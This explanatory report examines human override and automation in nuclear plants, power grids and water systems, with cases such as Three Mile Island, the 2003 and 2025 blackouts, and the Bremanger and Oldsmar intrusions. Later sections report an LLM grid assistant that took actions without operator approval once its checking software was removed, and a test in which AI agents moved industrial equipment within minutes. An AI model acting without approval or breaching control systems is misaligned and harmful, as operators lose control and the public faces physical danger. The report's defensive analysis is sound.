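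The operators' work comes later and takes more diagnosis. They find which pipe is leaking and isolate it, bring the pressure down in steps, or switch the cooling pumps to another source when the first tank runs low. They also check that the automatic equipment has done what its indicators show.

### When a human action counts

A safety analysis "credits" a human action when it relies on that action to keep an accident within limits. The NRC has detailed guidance for one such case, where operators act by hand because a software fault has disabled a digital protection system. The guidance applies the same timing condition as for the solvent tank, with much more evidence for each number.

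Analysts first calculate the time available by simulating the accident until it reaches a safety limit. They then estimate the time required from a list of everything the crew has to do, including reading alarms, following the procedure, talking to each other and walking to equipment. Operators try out the task, and later whole crews perform it in a realistic simulator. The company must make sure the result stays valid as equipment, procedures and staffing change.

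A hypothetical leak would damage the core 60 minutes after the first alarm. The slowest crew in the simulator takes 14 minutes to diagnose the leak and 6 to close a valve from the control room, which leaves a margin of 40 minutes. If the valve's motor fails, someone has to close it by hand in another building, which takes 25 minutes more and cuts the margin to 15. NRC staff look more closely at an action when the margin is under 30 minutes. A similar British rule of thumb is that a plant should not depend on anyone acting in the first 30 minutes of a fault.

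Simulator times are probably somewhat optimistic, because a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong, unlike a crew running a plant at four in the morning. The time required also holds only if the crew reaches the right diagnosis, which took more than two hours at Three Mile Island.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 04:00 on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened. Eight seconds into the accident, the reactor shut down automatically. The relief valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The valve's light on the control panel went out anyway, because it showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close.

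Water and steam were escaping through the valve. After about two minutes, two emergency pumps started automatically and sent roughly 1,000 gallons a minute into the system. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. They had learned in training never to let this tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operators stopped one and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

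The level was rising because the reactor was losing pressure. Water in the cooling system was boiling, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. No instrument showed the level in the reactor vessel. By the time the operators closed a back-up valve behind the stuck one at 06:22, much of the core had been without water. About half of it eventually melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and studies have not found clear health effects in the population nearby.

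The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The automatic system had responded correctly, and licensed operators with the authority to intervene overrode it. This is strong evidence that a human override is not always the safer choice.

Human intervention also helped during the accident, so the accident does not show that the plant needed less of it. Eight minutes in, an operator discovered that valves on the back-up supply to the steam generators were closed, and opened them. The automatic system had started the pumps for that supply but could not detect that the valves were blocking them. A person also finally closed off the leak. A program instructed to prevent an overfull pressuriser would have cut the cooling as the operators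 did, but faster. The underlying fault was that a single misleading measurement, together with a rule suited to other situations, was enough to switch off a protection.

In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling in a similar event, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged clearer instructions for operators, but these had not gone out by the time of the accident.

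### What changed afterwards

The NRC still let operators reduce emergency cooling, because unnecessary injection can also cause problems, but it changed the conditions for doing so. Before the accident, operators had to identify what had broken and then pick the procedure for it. The new emergency procedures start from symptoms, such as falling pressure or poor heat removal, so a crew can protect the core before it knows the cause. The procedures let operators cut back injection only when several measurements agree, including how far the water is from boiling.

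More than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes of the accident, with little to show operators which ones mattered. Control rooms later gained a direct indication of whether relief valves are open, a display of the margin to boiling, and a single screen showing the most important safety values. The manufacturer's training simulator could not reproduce the conditions the crew had faced, and Part 55 now requires a simulator that shows the plant's expected response to accidents. Each shift also gained an engineer, the shift technical advisor, to help the operators interpret unusual events. The minimum crew sizes and the emergency departure rule followed in 1983.

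### Part 53 and reactors that need no operator action

All these rules assume a plant that needs people to deal with an accident. Some newer designs are meant to shut down and cool themselves through gravity, natural circulation or the behaviour of the fuel. The NRC wrote a new set of rules, Part 53, partly with these designs in mind, and the final rule took effect on 29 April 2026. Part 53 is voluntary, as the law firm K&L Gates notes in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and existing plants can stay under the old rules.

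The *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* of Part 53 divide plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plant needs people to deal with some accidents and keeps the separate roles of operator and senior operator. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant does not need people to deal with accidents and may use generally licensed reactor operators, who combine the two roles.

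*Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria that a design must meet to qualify as self-reliant. Four require the company to show, through different analyses, that safety does not depend on human action. The remaining criterion is more demanding, because it requires the plant to rely only on safety features that credible human errors cannot disable, whether someone does the wrong thing or fails to act. Three Mile Island would have failed this criterion because its operators could turn down the pumps. In a self-reliant plant, people may still run the reactor and shut it down, but they should have no override that defeats the protection.

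The staffing rules are looser in other ways too. Companies propose their own crew sizes in a staffing plan, which the NRC reviews. NRC guidance calls for an explanation of how engineers will be available to help when a situation falls outside procedures and training. An apparently earlier version, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, describes this as a replacement for a dedicated shift technical advisor. That seems reasonable if operators really would have time to reach an engineer by phone.

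Under Part 53, only licensed people may still handle the controls, and a senior operator or a generally licensed operator must still approve an emergency departure. But *Facility licensee requirements*, the section with these general duties, drops the consent rule for other equipment that affects the reactor's power. A licensed person need only monitor the plant, so oversight of that equipment shifts from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop.

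Part 53 also allows load following, in which the plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as those from the electricity grid. K&L Gates says that the older section 50.54 does not allow this. Part 53 requires that a demand that would threaten safe operation can be rejected immediately. A licensed operator can do this, but so can an automated control system or a protection system with stricter limits than usual. The monitoring rule does not apply during load following.

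The general duties in Part 53 require a person to monitor the reactor, but don't say that the person must be at the controls or on site. Part 57, a separate proposal for very small reactors, addresses remote operation more explicitly. According to the NRC, it would let applicants include design features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. It could also allow one licensed operator to oversee a fleet of reactors, Power Magazine reports. That may be safe enough if each reactor can stay safe without intervention. It would be harder to manage an earthquake or network intrusion that affected all the reactors at once, because one person would have to understand problems at several plants.

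Part 57 was still a proposal in March 2026, when the NRC listed it in *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The same list includes a planned proposal to amend Parts 50 and 55. The executive order behind these changes called for final rules within 18 months, or by late November 2026, so the older operator rules may change soon. This section describes Part 55 as of July 2026.

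### Artificial intelligence

In 2024, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper neither bans AI from control functions nor sets requirements for it. The regulators want developers to start from existing nuclear safety principles, assume that the AI can fail, and design the rest of the plant so that a failure does not cause an accident. The scrutiny a use needs depends on the consequences of a failure and on how much the AI does by itself, so a program that moves control rods needs far more than a document search tool.

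The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI has a four-level scale of autonomy. At the first two levels, AI gives people insights or works with them, and people decide. At the third, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the fourth, it decides with no human intervention. The scale helps the NRC prepare for applications, but it is not advance approval of any level.

Under US law, an AI system cannot hold an operator's licence, which requires a medical examination among other things. But reactors have long had automatic controllers, and the law treats these as equipment, not operators. An AI controller would presumably be treated the same way and go through a design review rather than licensing. Part 53 defines automation as any device or system that accomplishes a function or task, partially or fully, which is broad enough to include AI. The company would have to show that the AI is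 reliable, which is as hard as in a chemical plant's safety system.

As of 2025, the known uses of AI at nuclear plants were mostly informational. Pacific Gas and Electric installed Neutron Enterprise, a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The tool runs on computers at the site and searches and summarises the plant's technical documents. Other companies use machine learning to sort workers' fault reports, or to predict how a core will behave when engineers plan the next load of fuel.

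These tools can still affect safety. If a search tool leaves out the latest revision of a procedure, a technician may carry out the wrong steps. If a sorting program ranks a sticking valve as routine, the valve may go unrepaired for months.

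## Electricity grids: authority to switch lines and cut off customers

Grid operators may be hundreds of kilometres from the equipment they control, whereas nuclear plant operators work close to theirs. The lines, power stations and customers they deal with are also often divided among several companies. Grid rules therefore have to specify who has the authority to give orders, as well as who is qualified to give them.

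### Who may give orders

In the United States and most of Canada, reliability standards come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards divide authority over the grid among three main roles:

- A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in one area. It may order lines in or out of service and, in an emergency, order utilities to disconnect customers.
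- A balancing authority keeps generation equal to consumption and may order power stations to produce more or less.
- A reliability coordinator monitors a wider region and may give orders to the other two.

One organisation can hold several roles. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, holds all three.

A power station or local utility must carry out an order, even if it loses money by doing so, unless the order is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The people who give the orders must hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through continuing training. The certificate covers a type of role, so it is less specific than a reactor operator's licence, which is issued for a named plant.

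NERC defines an "operating instruction" as a command to change or preserve the state of grid equipment, which excludes discussion of possible options. This resembles the distinction between control applications and informational tools. If a program recommends opening a line, there is no operating instruction until a certified operator tells a technician to open it.

Many changes to the grid need no spoken order. For decades, control rooms have used a program called automatic generation control, which sends new set points to power stations every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. Operators watch while it runs, an arrangement called "human on the loop." People decide the larger and rarer steps, such as taking a major line out of service or cutting off part of a city.

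### Repeating orders back

Suppose an operator phones a substation technician and asks them to open breaker 14. The technician repeats the order and waits for the operator to confirm it before opening the breaker. If the technician repeats "breaker 40", the operator can correct the mistake before the wrong breaker is opened.

NERC's *COM-002-4* requires the receiver of a spoken order to repeat it, though not necessarily word for word. The operator who gave the order must confirm a correct repetition, reissue the order after an incorrect one, and take some other action if the receiver does not answer or has not understood. According to FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*, the 2015 order that approved the rule, companies must also train staff in the procedure and assess every year whether they follow it. Some utilities go further. *Communications*, part of the switching manual of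 Snohomish PUD, a Washington State utility, requires the system operator to speak directly to the employee in charge of the switch, so that no intermediary can garble the message.

In comments that NERC (2013) collected on a draft of the standard, one respondent objected that having to repeat an order back could make an already tense situation worse. The final standard is strictest in emergencies, when a single failure to repeat an order back can be a violation. That seems right, because repeating an order takes perhaps ten seconds, and an emergency that leaves less time than that is too fast to handle by phone anyway. A bigger limitation is that the procedure catches misheard orders but not wrong orders that were heard correctly.

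### Ohio, 14 August 2003

These rules owe much to a 2003 blackout that affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

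The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, when the alarm software in its control room failed at about 14:14. Nothing alerted the operators to the failure, so they took the lack of new alarms to mean that all was well. At 15:05:41 a 345-kilovolt line touched a tree and disconnected, and two more did the same at 15:32 and 15:41. All three were carrying less than their rated load, the first only 44% of it, but the trees beneath them had grown too tall.

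FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed servers at 15:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Other companies phoned about strange readings, but the operators, whose own screens showed nothing unusual, discounted the calls. The regional reliability coordinator should have provided a second check, but its program for estimating the state of the grid was not working for most of the afternoon.

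The operators did have some evidence of trouble. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the task force's interim report, describes one operator who was already concerned about low voltage at 13:13, an hour before the alarms failed, and asked power stations to help raise it. The operators also had the authority to disconnect customers. According to investigators cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, FirstEnergy could have prevented the whole event by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland, or 2.4% of what the region eventually lost. The operators had an hour to do this after the first line failed, but they took the whole hour to notice the problem, which is the "time to notice" in the timing condition.

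NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act, including the failure to trim trees, rather than to software. This is a fair assignment of responsibility, since a grid should survive the loss of an alarm program. But the failed alarms are probably the best explanation for why qualified people with the authority to prevent the blackout never used that authority.

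The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the reliability rules mandatory, since they had been voluntary until then. Congress gave them legal force in 2005, and from 2007 a company in the United States could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for a violation. The task force also recommended tighter communication in emergencies, which eventually led to the repeat-back rule. It further recommended shielding operators who disconnect customers under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. Operators need this protection because someone who cuts off 1,500 megawatts and prevents a blackout can never prove that the blackout would have happened.

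### Protection that acts alone

A protective relay measures current and voltage on a line and, if they indicate a short circuit, opens a breaker within roughly a tenth of a second. This protects the equipment, but losing the line can harm the rest of the grid. At 16:05:57 on the day of the 2003 blackout, another Ohio line was heavily overloaded, and its relay disconnected it after measuring a high current and a low voltage, which resemble the effects of a distant short circuit. Within seven minutes the blackout spread across much of the north-east, and 263 power plants shut down, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. NERC later limited how sensitive such relays may be to overloads, partly to give operators a chance to act first.

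Automatic load shedding usually responds to the grid's frequency, which falls when power stations produce less than customers use and the generators slow down. The initial rate is roughly

rate of fall = normal frequency × shortfall ÷ (2 × H)

where the shortfall is a fraction of the total load, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that load. With a normal frequency of 50 hertz, a shortfall of 10% and an H of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz a second. In continental Europe, relays start disconnecting customers at 49 hertz, which this grid would reach after 1.6 seconds, and continue in steps down to 48 hertz, after 3.2 seconds. An operator could not even pick up the phone in that time.

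Engineers decide in advance at which grid frequency each group of customers loses power and which circuits to spare because they supply a hospital. Operators decide when to reconnect the customers who were cut off.

The frequency in Ohio stayed close to normal while the lines failed one after another, so relays that respond to changes in frequency were not triggered. The area around Cleveland and Akron had no automatic scheme to disconnect customers when the voltage fell. Such a scheme might have cut off customers when the operators did not.

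### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout had the opposite voltage problem. The times in the table come from the final report of ENTSO-E's expert panel, including details in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The control room's actions come from *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) by Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator.

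| Time | What happened | Response | Room for a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, and average voltage falls | Operators connect extra lines, cut exports to France by 800 megawatts and disconnect shunt reactors | Yes, minutes |
| 12:16 to 12:22 | Oscillations return | Operators connect more lines, cut exports further and disconnect more reactors | Yes, minutes |
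| 12:22 to 12:32 | Voltage rises but stays within Spanish limits | Operators reconnect some reactors and ask for a gas plant to start | Yes, about 10 minutes |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage climbs as renewable plants reduce output | Manual switching is too slow | Hardly any |
| 12:32:57 to 12:33:18 | Generators totalling 2,010 megawatts disconnect in three main steps | Overvoltage protection acts | None |
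| 12:33:19 to 12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and the grid collapses | Load shedding and line protection act | None |

All the useful human decisions came in the first half hour, and they involved a trade-off between damping the oscillations and limiting the voltage. Damping was urgent, and connecting more lines and reducing exports helped, but lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. The operators switched in 11 lines, and *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes the result as better damping and worse overvoltage. The shunt reactors, which hold voltage down, had gone out of service because the voltage was too low at the time, but they were needed again a quarter of an hour later.

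The operators do not appear to have been careless. French and Spanish operators followed a common protocol, and Red Eléctrica traced the first oscillation to a solar plant whose control system had probably malfunctioned. When the operators saw the voltage rising, they tried to bring in more generation that could control it. They approved a gas plant at 12:26, but it needed an hour and a half to start, so the approval could do little to help before about 14:00.

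The screens also made the grid look safer than it was. At 12:30 the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network was within the Spanish range of 375 to 435 kilovolts. The upper limit in most of Europe is 420, and some Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435, so a voltage could be within limits and leave almost no margin before those generators were allowed to disconnect. According to pv magazine's account of the final report, operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power (the part of the power flow that governs voltage) that the grid needed and the amount generators were supplying.

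Sources disagree about how much of this was the grid operator's fault. Red Eléctrica (2026), the operator, says the final report shows no cause attributable to the company, whereas pv magazine attributes responsibility to the company, the generators and the regulations. The panel did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica's claim seems too strong, because the panel included manual switching of shunt reactors among the causes, and the company's control room did that switching. The company may well have followed every rule in force.

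Load shedding can worsen an overvoltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further, and it can also disconnect rooftop solar panels on the same circuits. The panel recommended that grid operators automate their shunt reactors and update their defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes. People now approve each switching of a reactor, and automation would remove that approval. The events of the last 90 seconds are a strong reason to make the change, provided that engineers choose the voltage thresholds carefully.

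### Language models in the control room

Both blackouts might suggest a use for AI, since operators in Ohio missed what was happening and operators in Spain had to weigh one danger against another. Researchers have built a number of assistants based on large language models. Some only analyse, while others can carry out actions, nearly always in a simulation:

| System | What it does | Can it act? |
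|---|---|---|
| ChatGrid | Answers questions about grid data and displays them | No |
| aLLarMa | Retrieves information to help interpret alarms | No actions described |
| GridMind | Runs calculations of power flows and of what happens if equipment fails | Yes, on standard test grids |
| Grid-Agent | Plans and tests ways to bring a grid back within its limits | Yes, in simulation |

The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) classes GAIA, a language model trained for dispatching power stations, as able to execute actions, but *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) lists it as calling no tools. In this literature, "executing an action" can mean little more than producing a dispatch plan that another program could use.

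No grid operator appears to have reported publicly that it lets a language model switch lines or disconnect customers. The uses of AI that two operators have announced are informational. In July 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI tool that reads and analyses notices of equipment outages. PJM is working with Google on AI for processing applications to connect new power stations, which is planning work done away from the control desk. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, write that the skills of AI agents "have barely reached engineering workflows" that need verified calculations. Their own results suggest a reason, since an agent they built to repair simulated grids after equipment failures fully fixed 17 of 39 cases, although it reduced total violations by about half.

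The assistant by Mylonas and colleagues shows how people in a control room might keep the authority to approve actions. It works on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a computer model supplied with the grid's measurements. The language model can only choose from a list of permitted tools and fill in their inputs. Separate software then checks each request, and the operator must approve any request with side effects before it runs. Each approval is valid once, for one user, session, tool and exact set of inputs, so nobody can reuse it for a different action.

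Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models. In all 1,416 runs, no action that required approval went ahead without it. When they repeated the test with one of the models and removed the checking software, that model acted without approval in all 45 runs that should have required it. The checking software alone had prevented unapproved actions, which is good evidence that a grid operator should not rely on instructions to the model. The benchmark did not measure whether a tired operator would approve the right requests.

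The same software also copies every number in an answer from a calculation. Without it, only 39.2% of the model's answers contained numbers that the calculations supported. The other 61% could badly mislead an operator, even if the assistant never operates a breaker itself.

### A simulation before each command

Rafy's prototype, TwinGridShield, puts a physical check where Mylonas and colleagues put a person. The AI agent has no credentials for the grid's controls. It can only propose one of four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load, or do nothing. A separate program handles each proposal as follows:

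1. It checks the format, for example that the line exists and that the numbers are in a permitted range.
2. It applies the command to a simulated copy of the grid and calculates the new power flows.
3. It checks that the simulated grid is still in one piece, that every line and generator is within its limits, and that no more customers lose power than the rules allow.
4. If both the format and the simulated result are acceptable, it releases the command. Otherwise it blocks the command, lists the limits that would be broken, and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

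In a made-up example, two identical parallel lines carry 80 megawatts each, and the model gives each a rating of 180. The agent proposes to open one line. The other would then carry 160 megawatts, so the program releases the command. If the lines carried 100 megawatts each, the remaining one would carry 200, and the program would block the command.

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a standard test grid with 14 nodes, 5 generators and 20 lines and transformers. A random source, not a language model, proposed the commands. In 500 trials meant to represent an agent under attack, Rafy set this source to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, and it produced 421 of them. Checking only the format let all 421 through, because each was correctly formatted. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let through 210. TwinGridShield released none and blocked no safe commands. Its check typically took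 less than a millisecond, although a real grid is far larger.

The zero is less impressive than it sounds. Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe and to check them, so the result mainly confirms that the program applies its own rules correctly. It also gives no estimate of how often a real language model would propose something dangerous. Rafy is open about both points and treats a second experiment, in which the model no longer matches the grid, as the main test:

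| Error in the model | Unsafe commands accepted, if customers' actual demand differs from the measurements by up to this much | Unsafe commands accepted, if real line ratings are this much lower than modelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in line ratings do more damage than errors in demand, because the rating errors all go in the same direction while the demand errors partly cancel out. In the example above, if the real ratings were 20% below the modelled ones, each line could carry only 144 megawatts. The program would still release the command to open a line, and the remaining line would be overloaded at 160 megawatts.

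An error of 20% is not extreme. A line can carry less on a hot, windless day, and in Ohio the first line failed at 44% of its rating because of a tree that no grid model included. Rafy suggests adding safety margins to the ratings, though these would block more safe commands. The simulation also treats voltage as constant, so it could not have shown the Spanish operators that connecting more lines would raise it. Real control rooms would need a fuller model.

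The operator sees only the commands that the program rejects, so nobody reviews the 30% of unsafe commands that it wrongly accepts. Because the simulated grid must satisfy every limit after the command, the program would also reject a step that only partly relieves an overload, which may be the best step available in an emergency. The rejected command then goes to the operator, who has less time left to act. For critical actions such as cutting off a city district, it would probably be better to require both the simulation and an operator's approval whenever there is time for both.

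## Water works and dams: intrusions through remote control

Large power grids have control rooms staffed day and night, but many dams and small waterworks have few or no staff on site, so their owners and engineers often operate them remotely. If the remote connection carries commands as well as readings, an intruder who gets into it can empty the reservoir or change what is in the water. Access to the controls therefore needs stronger protection than access to the readings.

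### Bremanger, April 2025

In April 2025, an intruder got into the control system of a dam at Lake Risevatnet, in Bremanger in western Norway, and fully opened a water valve. The Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek describes one remotely controlled valve, though some other reports mention several valves or a flood gate. According to heise online's *Cyberattack*, the control panel was easy to reach over the web and only a weak password protected it.

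The valve stayed open for about four hours, so probably nobody was watching it continuously. Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* puts the extra flow at 497 litres a second, or about 7,200 cubic metres in total, enough to fill nearly three Olympic swimming pools. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) reports that the dam's owner, Breivika Eiendom, discovered the problem on 7 April and told the authorities on 10 April.

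The riverbed could take 20,000 litres a second, about 40 times the extra flow. Physical limits therefore provided nearly all the protection for people, and the owner's correction stopped the loss of water. If the owner had noticed nothing, the water would have kept running, still well within the river's capacity. If the valve had been large enough to flood the valley, a correction after four hours would probably have come too late to help. If the owner had also noticed nothing, the flood would have continued until the reservoir ran low or someone downstream raised the alarm.

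On 13 August, the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST) linked the intrusion and a second attack, on an industrial system that it did not identify, to a pro-Russian hacker collective, according to *Need for continuous increased vigilance and heightened preparedness* from Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator. ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* treats the statement as an official attribution to Russia, while The Record's *Norway police believe pro-Russian hackers were behind April dam sabotage* says only that PST "suspects" pro-Russian hackers. A pro-Russian group does not necessarily take orders from Russia, although PST's head, Beate Gangås, described such operations as methods that Russia uses.

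Gangås said the attackers wanted to cause fear and chaos and to show what they could do, according to Hackread's *Norway Blames Pro-Russian Hackers for Dam Cyberattack*. That could explain why they chose a dam that does not produce electricity. In its *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), PST expects more Russian cyber operations this year and warns that sabotage may also affect civilian infrastructure.

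### Oldsmar, February 2021

The waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, adds sodium hydroxide to its water to control acidity and remove metals. Staff could operate a plant computer remotely through TeamViewer, a desktop-sharing program. On 5 February 2021, an operator noticed a brief remote connection at about 8:00 but was not concerned, because supervisors regularly connected that way, according to *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021).

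At about 13:30 somebody apparently connected again. The operator watched the mouse pointer move through the treatment software for three to five minutes and raise the sodium hydroxide setting from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, the Miami Herald reported. The operator immediately reset it to 100.

Besides the operator, two safeguards could have kept the changed setting from harming the public. The sheriff said, in a report carried by Zeus News, that the water would have taken more than a day to enter the supply. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) cites the city manager, Al Braithwaite, as saying that the change would also have set off alarms for pH, a measure of acidity. Both officials had an interest in reassuring residents. The delay depends on pipes and tanks, which an intruder cannot change remotely, but the alarms are a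 separate safeguard only if the same remote connection could not be used to switch them off.

The equipment probably imposed another limit. A hypothetical plant that treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour uses 10 kilograms of sodium hydroxide an hour at 100 parts per million. At 11,100 parts per million it would need 1,110 kilograms an hour, far more than a pump sized for normal dosing is likely to deliver, and would empty a two-tonne store in under two hours. If the pump could deliver the full dose, and neither the operator nor an alarm stopped it, the water would be caustic enough to burn people.

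There may have been no intruder. In 2023 Braithwaite, by then no longer city manager, told a conference that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access, and that the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it by accident. The FBI told reporters that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. A slip is plausible because typing two extra ones in front of 100 gives 11100. The operator did describe somebody else moving the pointer for several minutes, but the operator may also be the person who made the mistake.

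*Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025), a survey report from the SANS Institute, a security training company, still lists Oldsmar among real attacks despite the doubts about it. Better records might have settled the matter, but a Massachusetts state advisory reported soon after the event that the plant's computers shared one password for remote access, so even a complete log might not have shown who was connected. Poor records are common. *OT/ICS Report* (Sivesind, 2026) summarises findings by the security company Dragos that companies monitor fewer than 10% of OT networks and in most cases never record the data needed to confirm an attack.

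### Protecting the controls

Some protections work against mistakes as well as intruders. The table gives the likely effect of five of them:

| Protection | Bremanger | Oldsmar, if there was an intruder | Oldsmar, if an employee slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control panel on the open internet | Makes the attack much harder | Makes the attack much harder | None |
| Strong login, with a second factor such as a code from a phone | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents it | None |
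| Remote users can read but not change settings | Prevents the valve from opening | Prevents the change | None, if the employee was at the plant |
| Approval of each remote connection by someone on site | Prevents it, if nobody approves | Alerts the operator before the change | None |
| Range limit on the setting | Little, since fully open is a normal position | Blocks 11,100 | Blocks 11,100 |

A dosing control that accepts 111 times the normal value is badly configured, no matter who enters it. This is probably the firmest lesson from Oldsmar, because it does not depend on what the FBI was able to find.

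Remote access is still the more common weakness. Unauthorised external access accounted for half of the incidents in the SANS (2025) survey. In the water sector, Parsons found that only 49% of respondents had a formal policy on remote access, while 35% relied on informal ones. Havtil passes on advice to use hardened remote access, scan regularly for exposed connections and keep central logs. It also recommends planning how to restrict suppliers' access when the threat rises, which is easier than deciding during an attack what connections the plant can do without.

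IEC 62443 organises such measures around zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. At a dam, the valve controller and its local panel could form one zone, the remote access server another, and the office computers a third. The conduit to the valve zone might allow only the server to read the water level and two named people to move the valve. An intruder who steals an office password still has to get through two more boundaries to reach the valve.

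The standard also has four security levels, which describe the attacker a zone should withstand:

- Level 1: casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2: deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills.
- Level 3: sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial systems.
- Level 4: the same, with extensive resources and strong motivation.

Security levels are not probabilities, unlike the safety integrity levels used for trips, because nobody can calculate how often a determined person will try to break in. Getting past a weak password on an exposed panel takes about a level 2 attacker, so stopping the Bremanger intrusion would not have required protection against the most capable attackers.

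At the higher security levels of IEC 62443, a system must be able to refuse a connection from an untrusted network unless someone in an assigned role approves it. At Oldsmar, this requirement would have made the operator ask who was connecting at 8:00. At the highest level, the system must also be able to require two people's approval for actions that could seriously affect the process. The standard advises against dual approval where an immediate response is needed, as in an emergency shutdown.

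A unidirectional gateway is a stricter safeguard because it only lets data leave the site. The owner of a dam, or a successful intruder, can see the valve position remotely but can't move the valve. National cybersecurity agencies recommend a similar arrangement for AI systems that analyse plant data. However, the owner also loses remote override. If the site is an hour's drive away, a valve that fails open for a reason other than an intrusion stays open for at least that hour. One-way flow therefore suits a site like Bremanger, where the river can carry the released water, better than one where someone has to close a gate within minutes.

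### Running the plant by hand

If an intruder controls the remote system, or the owner has to disconnect it, people need another way to run the process. At a dam this may be a handwheel on the valve. At a waterworks, staff have to read gauges, test samples and set the dosing pumps themselves.

In its latest survey, presented on 10 November in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (Christopher, 2026), SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially capable, and 40% did not know. The answers are the practitioners' own estimates, and *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) points out that seven vendors sponsored the survey, several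 of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The 40% figure seems the most worrying, because a site can usually find out by trying to run in manual mode.

Parsons's earlier survey of water utilities looks far better, with 61% reporting that they had tested and confirmed manual operation. But it covered only one sector, and the finding doesn't specify that manual operation could last 48 hours. Duration matters because manual work needs more people. Suppose a waterworks normally has one operator per shift but needs five to run by hand. Covering two days in 12-hour shifts would then take 20 worker-shifts, but eight trained people working one shift a day can cover only 16. The plant would pass an afternoon's test but wouldn't have enough staff for the full two days.

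Senior security executives were much more optimistic than practitioners. In a separate SANS survey, all who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, 62% of them temporarily on manual controls. The two results are hard to compare because the questions differed and SANS does not say how many executives replied. Despite this optimism, only 58% of the executives' organisations required plant managers and front-line staff, who would have to turn the valves, to take part in exercises, according to Zorz. *Risiko 2026* (2026), from Norway's National Security Authority (NSM), reports that inspections also found organisations had in many cases not tested or exercised their security measures.

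### Automated defence

Attacks may soon leave operators less time to respond. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, moved physical equipment within minutes, and got from a compromised perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Respondents to the 2026 SANS survey detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours.

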